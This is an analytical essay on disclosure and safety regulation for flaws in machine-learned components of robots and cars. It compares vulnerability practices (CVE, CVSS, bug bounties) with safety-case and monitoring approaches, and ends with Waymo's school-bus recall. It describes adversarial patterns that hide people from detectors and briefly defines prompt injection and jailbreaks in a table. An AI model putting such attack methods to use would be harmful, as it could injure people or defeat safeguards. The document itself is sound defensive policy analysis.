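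Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has published two relevant reports. In *Securing AI*, Lohn and Hoffman (2022) argued that vulnerability disclosure would have to change because many learned components have weaknesses that the manufacturer cannot or will not fix. They said disclosures should put mitigations, which reduce the risk without removing the flaw, ahead of patches, and should inform users as well as manufacturers. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn, et al., 2023) summarized a workshop of security specialists, lawyers and officials, who acknowledged similar differences from conventional software flaws but did not think them large enough to justify separate processes.

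Cattell and colleagues disagreed and proposed a parallel process, coordinated flaw disclosure, that would cover any unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated purpose, including bias and other errors that involve no attacker. In 2025 Longpre and other researchers called for legal protection for people who test AI systems and for a Disclosure Coordination Center. Bugcrowd, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting vulnerabilities, called the centre "a brilliant idea". Its competitor HackerOne also backed the proposals, according to Cohen and Sherrets in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*. Both companies would probably gain business from the proposals.

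In *FLARE-AI*, the newest proposal, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present a working open-source form that produces one standard report and can send it to several AI developers, security agencies and databases at once. They designed it after comparing 12 existing reporting systems and consulting 49 experts.

Adoption has been uneven. American medical-device law and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act now require manufacturers to run coordinated disclosure, but neither specifies how disclosure should work for a model. Longpre and colleagues write that CERT/CC and similar bodies have begun to include AI in their work, and that several organizations have committed to connecting FLARE-AI to their own systems. In AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration*, Cattell described the flaw process as mostly untested at a time when a public event for attacking AI models was trying out parts of it. Companies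 that sell AI have moved faster. Piao and colleagues found that seven of them made AI-related changes to their disclosure policies in 2023 and at least 20 did so in 2024.

### A place to send reports

A channel for reporting flaws in code can be as simple as an email address that somebody reads. A good one also states which products it covers and how soon the company will reply. Piao and colleagues examined the policies of 264 AI companies and found that 36 percent had no public channel and only 18 percent mentioned AI risks in their policies. The sample consists of companies that sell AI models, applications and development tools, so it is little direct evidence about carmakers or pump manufacturers, but it does include the kind of supplier from which a manufacturer might buy a model.

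A channel for reporting flaws does not guarantee a response. Piao and colleagues describe how researchers told the makers of several commercial language models that a single invisible change to a text's encoding could mislead the models. The researchers heard little back, and most of the makers released no fix at the time.

A report of a flaw in a learned component needs different evidence from a report about conventional software. One demonstration proves that a port is open, but one wrong answer from a learned component proves very little, because everybody expects it to make some mistakes. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. Telling the company that the filter missed one message is hardly useful, but it is useful to describe an easy way to get any message past the filter.

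Suppose a warehouse robot's manufacturer states that its detector misses one worker in 1,000, and a researcher reports five misses. Five misses in 5,000 ordinary scenes would match the stated rate. But if the researcher hung up a printed pattern and got five misses in 50 scenes, the pattern almost certainly matters, because at the stated rate the chance of five or more misses in 50 independent trials is about two in a billion. The manufacturer can't tell these cases apart if the researcher doesn't report the number of trials.

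Cattell and colleagues propose that each report include samples that a computer can automatically run through the model. The system would keep the samples and test them again after each update, because retraining can bring back an old error. For physical products, this seems the most useful part of their proposal. A programmer has little reason to expect a closed port to reopen, but a manufacturer that retrains its detector on snowy scenes cannot assume that last year's correction still works.

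They also propose that the developer publish a model card, a document describing what the model is for and which known weaknesses the developer doesn't intend to fix. An independent panel would settle disputes over whether a reported behaviour falls outside the card. The card protects the developer from complaints about ordinary errors, but also lets it write its own exclusions. In one of their sample entries, the developer warns that small alterations can fool an image model and tells users to keep it out of sensitive applications. A robot manufacturer that used the model to protect workers could not reasonably rely on such a warning. For regulated products, the safety regulator would have to approve the exclusions, and it could also settle disputes in place of the panel.

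The biggest practical problem may be knowing where to report a flaw. Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues consulted did not know which reporting systems existed. The 12 systems they compared accept different kinds of flaw, and their forms have between seven and 53 fields. FLARE-AI requires only six fields. Its first two questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it, so a person can report a dangerous error without knowing whether an attacker caused it. But FLARE-AI is meant for general-purpose AI and does not prepare reports in the format a particular regulator requires. A person who discovers that a car misreads signs would still need to contact NHTSA separately.

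### Legal protection for researchers

Researchers need assurance that a company won't sue them or report them to the police for testing its product. For code, companies usually provide this through a "safe harbour", a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow their rules. Piao and colleagues report that, among AI companies with disclosure policies, about two thirds of the policies that mention AI risks include a safe harbour, compared with 18 percent of those that don't. Companies with more developed policies are also more likely to mention AI, so the difference may reflect experience more than special concern for people who test models.

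The law on attacking models is less settled. The main American anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits accessing a computer without authorization. Someone who holds a printed pattern in front of a camera has not obviously accessed a computer. But Musser and colleagues point out that the statute also prohibits causing unauthorized damage to a computer, and defines damage as any impairment of the integrity of data or a system. A prosecutor could perhaps argue that fooling a detector impairs its integrity. Workshop participants advised against new anti-hacking laws for AI, because a broad offence might also criminalize the work of honest researchers.

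Contracts can obstruct researchers more than criminal law does. To measure an error rate, a researcher may have to send a model thousands of automated queries, and Bugcrowd notes that a provider's terms of service may forbid automated data collection or reverse engineering. A useful safe harbour has to override those terms. Cattell and colleagues also warn that a company can withdraw its permission when the findings are embarrassing. Researchers face this problem outside AI too, as when Volkswagen sued to delay two universities' publication of a vulnerability. For both models and code, protection should therefore come from the law or the regulator, at least for products that can injure people.

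### A period of secrecy

In coordinated disclosure, secrecy gives the manufacturer time to write a patch before attackers learn the details, and the deadline discourages delay. Lohn and Hoffman write that disclosure practices have in many cases shortened the time between discovering a vulnerability and fixing it, but they give no figures. The Jeep case fits this account because Fiat Chrysler agreed to a recall only after *Wired* published the story, although pressure from NHTSA also played a part.

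This bargain may not work for a learned component because there may be no patch to wait for. When the waiting period ends, the researcher must choose between publishing a working attack on products that are still vulnerable and leaving their users uninformed. Governments face a similar choice about the vulnerabilities they discover. Lohn and Hoffman describe the British government's policy as not disclosing vulnerabilities in software that is "vulnerable-by-design", since fixing one would bring no security benefit. If the government applied this reasoning to learned components, the public might hear about very few of their weaknesses.

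Academic custom is also an obstacle. Spring and colleagues observe that researchers who study attacks on models usually publish immediately, without warning anyone. This does little harm when a paper shows that a general type of attack works, because that is already publicly known. Publishing without warning is harder to defend when the paper includes a pattern that anyone can print to hide people from one company's robots.

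The best adaptation is to give the manufacturer time to find a mitigation. The *Responsible disclosure policy* of HiddenLayer, an AI security company, works roughly this way. It allows a 30-day extension in special circumstances, such as when a patch is nearly ready, and calls for an advisory listing possible mitigations if a fix is unlikely within the agreed time. The robot's manufacturer could use the time to tell warehouses to lower the robot's speed or fit a laser scanner. The researcher could then publish the error rates without the printable pattern.

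Withholding the pattern makes it harder for others to test their own systems. Lohn and Hoffman want researchers to provide more working attacks, because a warehouse cannot tell from a version number alone whether its own version of a model is vulnerable. They consider this fairly safe because attacks on models tend to be unreliable outside the laboratory. If an attack does work reliably against a particular product in use, the researcher should give the pattern only to people who need it for testing.

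### CVE identifiers

A CVE identifier refers to one vulnerability, usually in certain versions of one product. MITRE, an American non-profit, leads the scheme and lets other bodies assign them. The identifiers are useful because computers can look them up. For example, a hospital's scanning software might find version 2.2.31 of a web server, match it to an identifier and prompt the staff to install a later version.

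Under the rules, each problem that engineers can fix independently gets its own number. Such problems are hard to count in a learned component because there is no faulty line of code to change. If a thousand different T-shirt patterns make a detector overlook the wearer, they could count as a thousand vulnerabilities or as one. It is also unclear who should be responsible for a vulnerability in gradient descent itself, since no one owns the procedure.

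Spring and colleagues considered assigning vulnerability numbers to trained models instead. Their example was a T-shirt pattern that had fooled two types of person detector. Anyone could download versions of both detectors, and people had copied and adapted them many times, so tracing every affected product would be difficult. But focusing on one model and one attack makes the advice more specific. For instance, a factory could switch to infrared cameras, because a heat pattern that fools the detector is much harder to make than a printed shirt.

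A few such identifiers already exist. One covers a vulnerability in Face ID, Apple's facial recognition system, which Apple fixed by improving the models. Another covers an email filter from the security company Proofpoint. As Cattell and colleagues explain, the filter revealed its exact scores, which helped attackers copy its model. Proofpoint responded by revealing less information and did not need to alter the model. In both cases, a known company owned the product and could change it. A planted model flaw would usually meet the same conditions once investigators had traced it, because they could identify which versions contain the tampered parameters.

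Assigning an identifier to a weakness that nobody can remove is more troublesome. Many organizations have to fix any vulnerability with a CVE identifier within a set time. China's vehicle standard and the Cyber Resilience Act also restrict the sale of products with known vulnerabilities. If every detector had a permanent entry for its susceptibility to printed patterns, manufacturers would have to keep arguing that their mitigations were enough.

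For this reason, several analysts at CERT/CC thought that the 2020 notice described a weakness rather than a vulnerability. Security specialists list weaknesses separately in the Common Weakness Enumeration, which describes general kinds of mistake and sets no deadlines for fixing them. It already has an entry for recognition systems that handle adversarial inputs badly. It seems right to keep the general susceptibility on that list and to use a CVE identifier only for a particular product version for which the manufacturer can offer a fix or a specific mitigation.

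### The fear of a flood

Critics can object that listing weaknesses inherent in the technology would overwhelm the system. Spring and colleagues concede that, as of 2020, every trained model was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences. Every product with a learned component could therefore have permanently open entries, most of them rated critical. Security staff who see hundreds of warnings they cannot act on may start to ignore the ones that matter.

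Spring and colleagues replied that the number of entries would be manageable. They expected models to add no more than several hundred a year, when the scheme was already assigning about 20,000. Five hundred more would have been an increase of 2.5 percent. They also thought that a large number of open entries might help by making clear that anyone who uses these models where security matters needs to be careful.

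Their estimate may be too low now, and certainly would be if each customized version of a shared model counted separately. The volume of ordinary vulnerability reports is also growing. The second part of the reply is weak too, because a warning that applies equally to every detector doesn't help a buyer choose between them. The CVE rules already contain a better answer, which is to give a design one number when nobody can implement it securely, however many products use it. The general weakness would then need only one entry in either list, and researchers could reserve new numbers for flaws that make one product worse than another.

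### Severity scores

The usual measure of a vulnerability's severity is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, four metrics cover how easily an attacker can exploit the vulnerability, one covers whether the damage can spread beyond the vulnerable component, and three cover the effects on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. The scorer assumes a reasonable worst case.

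Spring and colleagues tried this on the 2020 notice. They assumed that an attacker could work over a network, with little difficulty, no login and no help from the user. The damage could spread, because a fooled model can change how a whole car behaves. They rated the loss of integrity as high and, since the car might crash, the loss of availability as high too. Even with no loss of confidentiality, the result was the maximum. The formula gives 3.9 for ease of exploitation and 5.8 for impact, then multiplies the total by 1.08 and caps it at 10:

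1.08 × (3.9 + 5.8) ≈ 10.5, capped at 10.0

The score depends heavily on how the attacker reaches the vulnerable component, which is hard to classify. For stickers on a stop sign, "network" is plainly wrong. Changing only that value to "physical" lowers the score to 7.3. But "physical" means that the attacker must touch or manipulate the vulnerable component, and a person who puts stickers on a sign never goes near the car.

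CVSS doesn't measure how many people might be hurt, and it reflects an attack's success rate only through a choice between low and high complexity. The same detector might sort holiday photographs in one product and stop a robot in another, so a score for the detector alone means little. Some of these complaints predate learned components. Spring and colleagues note that people had already criticized CVSS as a poor fit for medical devices and robots.

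Four of the AI companies that Piao and colleagues studied have started to write their own severity scales for AI, including Google, which assesses impact and probability. For physical products, the FDA's method of rating ease of exploitation and then harm to patients is more suitable. Its rating applies to the finished product and can include measured success rates. Regulators should use this method instead of CVSS for flaws in learned components.

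### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials shows which products contain a vulnerable library. Machine-learning components need such a list at least as much, because many products can share one model. Suppose the robot's manufacturer bought its detector from a specialist, which had adapted it from a free public model. If a researcher discovers that someone planted a flaw in the public model, the news has to pass through both the specialist and the manufacturer before it reaches the warehouse. Musser and colleagues found no standard way of tracking models and datasets.

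Dempsey proposed extending bills of materials to AI, but listing only the model's name would not be enough. Software companies often publish a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. A fingerprint of the model's parameters would reveal tampering after approval. But adapting a model also changes its fingerprint, even if a planted flaw survives. The bill of materials therefore needs to record which model the developer started from, where the training data came from and who labelled it.

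Manufacturers may refuse to publish this information because it reveals trade secrets. They could give a regulator the full list in confidence and give customers only enough to identify the original model. Alternatively, Piao and colleagues suggest that companies building on someone else's model either forward reports to its provider or disclose which AI services they use, so that researchers can report to the provider directly.

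### Bug bounties

Many companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities. When the vulnerability is in code, the company pays once, fixes it and does not have to pay for it again. But if retraining leaves a detector open to countless other patterns, the company could keep paying for reports of the same underlying weakness.

The policies that Piao and colleagues studied reflect this difficulty. Companies that mention unauthorized access to data in an AI product always accept reports of it. They are less consistent about flaws in the model's own behaviour:

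| Type of report | Companies that accept it, out of those that mention it |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to data | 9 of 9 |
| Adversarial examples, which cause induced model errors | 4 of 5 |
| Prompt injection, in which text that a model reads contains hidden instructions | 10 of 14 |
| Jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safety rules | 3 of 11 |
| Hallucinations, in which a model makes up facts | 1 of 7 |

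Only five companies account for the encouraging figure for adversarial examples. The most common reasons companies give for rejecting reports are that the behaviour is expected or that the report shows no real effect on security. OpenAI excluded model problems because they "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly", and Google said that preventing jailbreaks might be completely infeasible. The size of rewards does not seem to be the obstacle. Of 33 programmes that published their rewards for AI vulnerabilities, 20 used the same scale as for other vulnerabilities, nine paid more than for most conventional ones of similar severity, and four paid less.

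Bounties can still work if the company pays for new information rather than for each failure. Cattell and colleagues describe a contest to evade malware detectors in which the organizers banned known tricks and rewarded the most novel ones. Anthropic has focused one of its bounty programmes on universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests. A robot manufacturer could direct rewards to the attacks most likely to injure someone by paying for a pattern that hides people from its robots at several distances and in different lighting, but not for minor variations on it.

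### Mandatory reports of attacks

The Cyber Resilience Act's 24-hour warning is meant to alert other users of a product before an attacker reaches them. When an attacker exploits a flaw in code, the evidence might be an intruder's program on a server or a record of strange logins.

An induced model error may leave no such evidence. Musser and colleagues add that detecting some attacks on models takes knowledge of machine learning that many security teams lack, and that companies may have little incentive to look. Workshop participants from industry and government wanted to share information about such attacks but had no trusted forum. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database rely largely on news reports and mostly record accidents and misuse.

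Organizations will have to collect better evidence, and *Position* (2024), a paper on the gap between vulnerability disclosure and AI security, urges them to start recording AI security incidents now. Manufacturers of physical products should have to report harm or a dangerous malfunction whether or not anyone can prove an attack, as under the EU AI Act's rule on serious incidents. They could add evidence of an attack later. The existing rule can stay for planted flaws, because altered parameters or mislabelled pictures may prove an attack in a way that a pattern on a wall does not.

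### Which practices carry over

| Practice | Verdict | What a learned component requires |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting channel | Carries over unchanged | The same channel, though reports need model versions and the number of trials |
| Legal protection for researchers | Carries over unchanged | The same promise, which terms of service must not cancel |
| Period of confidentiality | Needs changes | A deadline for a mitigation if no fix is likely |
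| CVE identifiers | Needs changes | Numbers for specific product versions, and one general entry for the inherent weakness |
| Bill of materials | Needs changes | The original model, the sources of training data and the companies that labelled them |
| Bug bounties | Needs changes | Payment for new and reliable attacks, not for each error |
| Mandatory reporting of exploited flaws | Needs changes | A duty that starts with harm or a dangerous malfunction, not proof of an attack |
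| CVSS severity scores | Does not fit | A rating of the finished product, based on measured success rates and possible injuries |

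## The case for handling model flaws as performance limits

Many safety engineers see the errors of a learned component, such as a detector, as a permanent property, like a car's longer stopping distance on a wet road. Engineers measure the extra distance, design the brakes and tyres accordingly, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They would treat a detector that misses some people in the same way, by limiting how often it misses them and how much harm a miss can do. They therefore think that coordinated disclosure, CVE identifiers and bug bounties, which were developed for flaws that somebody can fix, are the wrong starting point for learned components.

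### Living with faults

Car software engineers have long combined two approaches to faults, which Salay and Czarnecki (2018) describe in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* as finding and repairing them, and living with them while preventing them from causing failures. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard on malfunctions, relies mostly on the first. Salay and Czarnecki calculated how many of its recommended methods would still apply to learned components, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a written specification, about half of the methods for verifying and testing software no longer apply. If there is a specification but nobody can interpret the component's inner workings, almost all the testing methods still apply, but about three quarters of the verification methods do not. A neural network that detects pedestrians has both problems,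 since nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like or interpret the network's inner workings.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, conclude that engineers should trust learned components as little as possible. Critical control systems typically have to fail less than once in a billion demands, and testing alone cannot establish such a low failure rate. A manufacturer would need about three billion trials without a failure. A fleet of robots that met a million people a day would take more than eight years to complete them, and would have to start again if its detector were retrained. For conventional software, engineers compensate for the limits of testing by understanding the design almost completely, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for machine learning. They propose guarding the learned component with simpler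 systems instead, as engineers did when they first used off-the-shelf software of uncertain origin in critical products.

The National Academies give a sense of how much the guards have to do. Their report compares an image classifier that is right 97 percent of the time with a common safety target of one error in a billion. If the classifier is wrong three times in 100, the rest of the system may let through only about one in 30 million of its errors:

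0.000000001 / 0.03 ≈ 1/30,000,000

The comparison is rough, because the classifier labels a single photograph while a car gets many successive images of a pedestrian. Better models narrow the gap, but a model with 99.99 percent accuracy would still err 100,000 times too often. The National Academies conclude that the design of the whole system has to close the remaining gap.

### Limits before sale

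To apply this method to the warehouse robot, engineers first define its operating domain, which might be level indoor floors, a minimum brightness and a top speed of two metres per second. The robot then needs a way to detect when it has left that domain. A light meter is better for measuring brightness than a second learned component.

Unfamiliar objects are harder to deal with than bad light. The National Academies recommend that each learned component have a novelty detector that flags inputs unlike anything in the training data. But a network tends to learn only the features it needs for its task, so it may not detect what is unusual about a new object. Novelty detectors are also difficult to test, because once engineers have collected pictures of an unfamiliar object, they will usually want to train on them, which makes the object familiar.

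The next step is to look for conditions that trigger errors. The main standard for this is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, because the specification or performance of some part isn't good enough for the situation. The same reasoning applies to a robot. A detector that is poor at recognizing crouching figures has a *functional insufficiency*, and a worker kneeling in a dim aisle is a *triggering condition*. Engineers look for both in the sensors, the planning software and the parts that move the vehicle, and also consider foreseeable misuse. They then evaluate known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones.

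Ordinary training reduces a model's average error, which can be low even when the model fails badly in a rare, dangerous scenario. The National Academies therefore suggest dividing the operating domain into a catalogue of scenarios, each with its own target. For example, a model should miss a worker at a blind corner far less often than it misses one 30 metres away. A separate team should collect the test data, so that the people who trained the model don't also choose the data used to test it.

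Engineers must also decide how much risk may remain. Under ISO 21448, they set acceptance criteria, such as a maximum number of injuries per million hours of operation. If the product exceeds the limit, engineers can improve the design, restrict what the product does or, in some vehicles, hand control to a driver.

### Monitors and fallbacks

When engineers cannot remove an error through training, they can add a part that acts when the detector is wrong. One established design is Simplex, which *ADMITBench* (2026) describes as a system that lets an advanced controller run only while a trusted module can keep the system safe or switch to a verified fallback. A later version, Black-Box Simplex, works even if nobody can inspect the advanced controller, which would suit a manufacturer that buys its detector from a supplier.

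On the robot, the trusted module could be a laser scanner with a few lines of conventional code. The scanner measures the distance to the nearest object, and the code cuts power to the wheels if the object is within the robot's stopping distance. This distance is

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

where *v* is the speed, *t* the reaction time and *a* the rate of braking. At two metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at two metres per second squared, the robot needs 1.4 metres. At half the speed it needs only 0.45 metres. The code doesn't have to know whether the object is a person, so it needs no learned component.

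Other monitors check whether the assumptions behind the design still hold. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), engineers should specify the assumption each monitor checks, the signal it reads and how often, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who is responsible for resolving the problem. For example, the robot might read its light meter ten times a second and halve its speed within half a second if the aisle is too dark. The deadline matters because an alarm is useless if it comes too late for the robot to stop. Monitors can fail too, because their data is stale, their thresholds are badly chosen, or operators get so many alerts that they ignore them.

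A product can also respond to its own uncertainty. The National Academies give the example of a car that slows down to get a better look when it cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. This depends on calibration, meaning that when a model reports 99 percent confidence, it is right 99 percent of the time. But calibration holds only for conditions like those in which engineers measured it. An attacker may find a pattern that makes the detector confidently wrong, so the car won't slow down.

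Guards are harder to build for cars than for slow robots. A car cannot stop for every object near its path, so its guard has to recognize other vehicles and predict where they will go, which usually takes machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this difficulty and propose using several different guards, dividing the operating domain into much smaller ones, and guarding each learned guard with a simpler one until the last layer is conventionally engineered. This seems sound in principle, but the last layer may be able to do little more than brake.

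### Putting the argument in writing

The manufacturer presents all this work in a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains the usual structure. A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as "the robot stays within its injury limit in dim aisles". Evidence consists of facts such as test results. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, for example, that the laser scanner doesn't need light and so keeps working when it is too dark for the camera.

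UL 4600, a standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, mostly lists topics that a safety case must address. Its most useful rule lets a manufacturer exclude a condition such as snow from the car's operating domain, but the manufacturer must then show that the exclusion does not itself create an unacceptable risk, since snow may start falling during a trip (UL, 2023). In UL's example, the manufacturer argues that the car can stop in its lane despite the snow, and gives evidence that snow is rare enough locally to make the occasional stopped car acceptable. A company therefore cannot dismiss an accident just by saying the car was outside its operating domain.

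ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, makes the method more specific to machine learning. It extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in road vehicles and requires an argument written for each project. Engineers treat a training dataset much like a physical part, with its own requirements, design, checks and maintenance.

After sale, the manufacturer collects data from the field, reassesses the risk and periodically reviews the safety case. If it retrains the model, it has to validate and approve the new version before distributing it. American medical-device makers can get some of these changes approved in advance through predetermined change control plans. Because accidents are too rare to be the only source of information, the robot's manufacturer could also count how often the scanner stops the robot after the detector has reported a clear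 path. A rising count would show, before anyone was hurt, that the detector was getting worse.

Safety cases have traditionally assumed that the approved version stays the same. Lee and colleagues point out that a company relying on another firm's AI model may not control when the model changes. They mainly have general-purpose AI in mind, but a robot that uses a supplier's cloud-hosted detector could have the same problem. Its manufacturer would need a contract that prevents unannounced updates, or the safety case could describe a detector no longer in use.

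### Where the standards stop

These documents differ most in how they treat attackers. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate a system's intended use. Engineers who follow it will study snow on a stop sign but need not study stickers someone put there to cause a crash. ISO/PAS 8800 covers wrong outputs and other errors of AI components but leaves hazard analysis to other standards. It also sets no detailed requirements for reaching an acceptable risk, because uses vary widely and the technology changes quickly. ISO has marked both documents for revision.

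UL 4600 goes further because it covers malicious physical acts, and a manufacturer would struggle to argue that putting a printed pattern on a wall is not one. On information security, the standard requires a security plan but leaves out most of the details. It also sets no pass mark, and UL treats the level of risk society should accept as a policy question.

The National Academies want the scenario catalogue to include attacks, and they want engineers to test every learned component against them, including with software that searches for new attacks automatically. But this is a research agenda, and nobody can certify a product against it.

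None of the four documents specifies how good a detector has to be. According to UL, how to derive an acceptable performance level for one model from a limit for the whole vehicle is an open question. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) calls ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 insufficient for highly automated vehicles and adds two more standards to fill the gap. More standards may produce more complete safety cases, but someone still has to decide how well the detector must perform.

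Philip Koopman, a safety researcher who helped write UL 4600, said in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* that "acceptably safe" means an acceptably low rate of losses, and "it's not going to be zero". But in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, Koopman (2025) criticizes the car industry's definition of safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, which amounts to a car not being dangerous enough to recall. If regulators adopted that threshold for learned components, manufacturers would have to do little more than avoid the defects that already lead to recalls.

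### Once in a billion encounters, or every time

The main objection to this approach is that it relies on how often things happen by chance. Suppose 1,000 robots each meet a worker 1,000 times a day, which makes 365 million encounters a year. A certain printed pattern hides people from the detector nine times in ten, and something close enough to the pattern turns up by chance once in a billion encounters. The robots have no laser scanner. One miss in 100 injures somebody, since workers usually step aside. The expected number of injuries per year is:

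365,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 × 0.9 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0033

That is about one injury every 300 years across the whole fleet, so a sensible engineer would ignore the pattern and spend the money on the problem of dim aisles.

Now suppose someone prints the pattern and hangs it at a busy crossing where robots meet workers 1,000 times a day. The pattern is present at every encounter, so its probability is 1. The expected number of injuries per day at that crossing is:

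1,000 × 1 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 9

In practice, somebody would stop the robots after the first accident, which would come on average after about 110 encounters, or less than three hours if the warehouse runs day and night. The one-in-a-billion figure no longer affects the result. A pattern that turned up by chance only once in a trillion encounters would be just as dangerous if an attacker used it.

The annual figure excludes attacks because their frequency cannot be estimated from failure records. If attacks injured one person every ten years, the risk would be 30 times the accidental risk. Engineers who rank triggering conditions by frequency would still put the pattern near the bottom.

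### Planning for an attacker

Supporters of performance limits can reply that they don't need to know how often attacks will happen if they can keep the harm from each attack small. A warehouse can control who comes in and what hangs on its walls. If a supervisor checked the crossing every hour, an attacker could affect at most about 42 encounters before someone took the pattern down, and the expected number of injuries would fall from nine a day to about 0.4 per attack. These measures help less against an employee, who can put the pattern back up, and hardly at all on a public road.

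Independent sensors offer better protection. Suppose the manufacturer fits the laser scanner, which misses one person in 10,000 and is unaffected by the pattern. Even with the pattern on the wall all day, the expected number of injuries is:

9 × 1/10,000 = 0.0009

That is one injury in about three years of continuous attack. The result depends on the two sensors failing for different reasons. A second camera might add very little if its detector was trained on the same pictures, because one pattern might fool both. The National Academies suggest radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, as backups for cameras. These are good at detecting a person in the road, but they cannot read a temporary speed limit. A map can show where a permanent stop sign should be, but not where a road crew put one this morning. Independent sensors therefore protect better against collisions with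 people and objects than against misread signs.

Supporters also say that regulators should judge the whole product instead of the model's accuracy. If the detector misses a worker in one image out of 30, the robot will probably still brake because the detector finds her in the other 29. If it misses her for two seconds while the robot is moving at full speed, the robot travels four metres. A researcher who fools the detector in 90 percent of single images has not shown how often the robot would hit someone. The National Academies agree that engineers should evaluate the complete system where people will use it, but they found very few established methods for doing so.

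Judging the whole product can also make an attack look worse. In the calculation above, one miss in 100 caused an injury, averaged over all the places where robots meet workers. An attacker would choose a blind corner, where one miss in two might cause an injury. A fair test would put the pattern in the worst place within the operating domain and assume it is always there.

These replies are convincing for a slow machine in a controlled building, with a simple sensor that can stop it regardless of the camera's output, but weaker for a car that has to obey signs. They also work only because the engineers assume, as security specialists do, that an attack is under way, and ISO 21448 does not require that assumption.

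### A newly reported flaw

Suppose a researcher reports the pattern to a regulator. If the regulator opened a vulnerability case, it would confirm the attack, identify the affected versions and give the manufacturer a deadline for a fix or mitigation. If it treated the flaw as a performance limit, it would ask for the robot's safety case and find out which of its claims the report contradicts. It would ask whether the manufacturer already knew about this triggering condition, whether the scanner stops the robot when the detector misses someone, and whether the risk is still within the limit if the pattern is always present.

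| | Vulnerability case | Review of performance limits |
|---|---|---|
| What the regulator examines | The flaw in particular product versions | The safety case for the whole product |
| Main evidence | An attack that others can repeat | Error rates in each scenario and their effect on the product |
| Possible remedies | A fix or a mitigation for the flaw | Any change that brings the risk within the limit, including a lower speed or a narrower operating domain |
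| If nobody can remove the flaw | The entry may stay open indefinitely | The product can stay on sale if the remaining risk is acceptable |
| End of the process | The manufacturer releases a fix or mitigation | None, because monitoring continues |

The National Academies want regulators to do more before any such report arrives. Under their proposal, manufacturers should show that a product is safe enough before it is widely used, rather than waiting for investigators to examine accidents. Manufacturers should then report crashes and near misses caused by misperception to an independent, publicly funded body. After that body had analysed the causes, manufacturers would have to upgrade the products already in use.

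Reviewing a flaw as a performance limit is practical because nobody has to prove intent. The regulator can ask the same questions whether the model fails on a kneeling worker, a splash of mud or a printed pattern, and can order a lower speed the same day. This approach also avoids creating a list of permanent vulnerabilities that every manufacturer has to explain away.

But handling flaws as performance limits lacks some of the discipline of handling them as vulnerabilities. None of the four documents sets a deadline for answering an outside researcher or specifies how long to keep a working pattern secret. A manufacturer could also describe any inconvenient flaw as part of the residual risk, especially if it chose the limit itself. To prevent this, the regulator would have to set or at least approve the limit, and require a separate calculation that assumes an attack.

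Treating model flaws as performance limits works badly when someone planted the flaw. A detector that ignores anyone with a certain badge may make almost no errors in ordinary use, so its safety case may look excellent. But no regulator should accept that flaw as a limit of the technology, because somebody put it there.

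## Whether a flaw in a learned component can be repaired

People who would treat model flaws as vulnerabilities and people who would treat them as performance limits disagree partly about three questions of fact. Can a manufacturer repair a flaw in a learned component, or only make the errors rarer? Do attacks on learned components work against finished products, or mainly in laboratories? Can manufacturers update their products as fast as threats change, when a regulator may have to approve each update? The question of repair comes first because a deadline for disclosing a flaw makes most sense if the manufacturer can fix the flaw by then.

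The most detailed public evidence comes from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company. Waymo has had to tell NHTSA what its cars did wrong and what it changed, and outsiders could then see whether the cars repeated the mistake. None of the Waymo recalls described here involved an attacker.

### School buses

In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do. Its cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. Waymo's filing, which NHTSA published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes how the two interacted. When a car had stopped for a school bus, the software sometimes treated the car as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the red lights were still flashing. The older feature had not caused this before the prediction method changed.

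Waymo recorded the first known case on 22 September. Its engineers identified the behaviour in October, and the company installed a fix on the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December it decided to recall 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 school-bus violations by Waymo taxis. In a letter quoted in TTNews' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, its lawyer wrote that five of them came after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that updates were in place. Some cars did not receive the fix until 17 November, so those five do not prove that it failed. Violations after Waymo finished installing the fix are stronger evidence. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most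 of the incidents happened after that point, which led NHTSA to open an inquiry on 9 November 2026 into whether the remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

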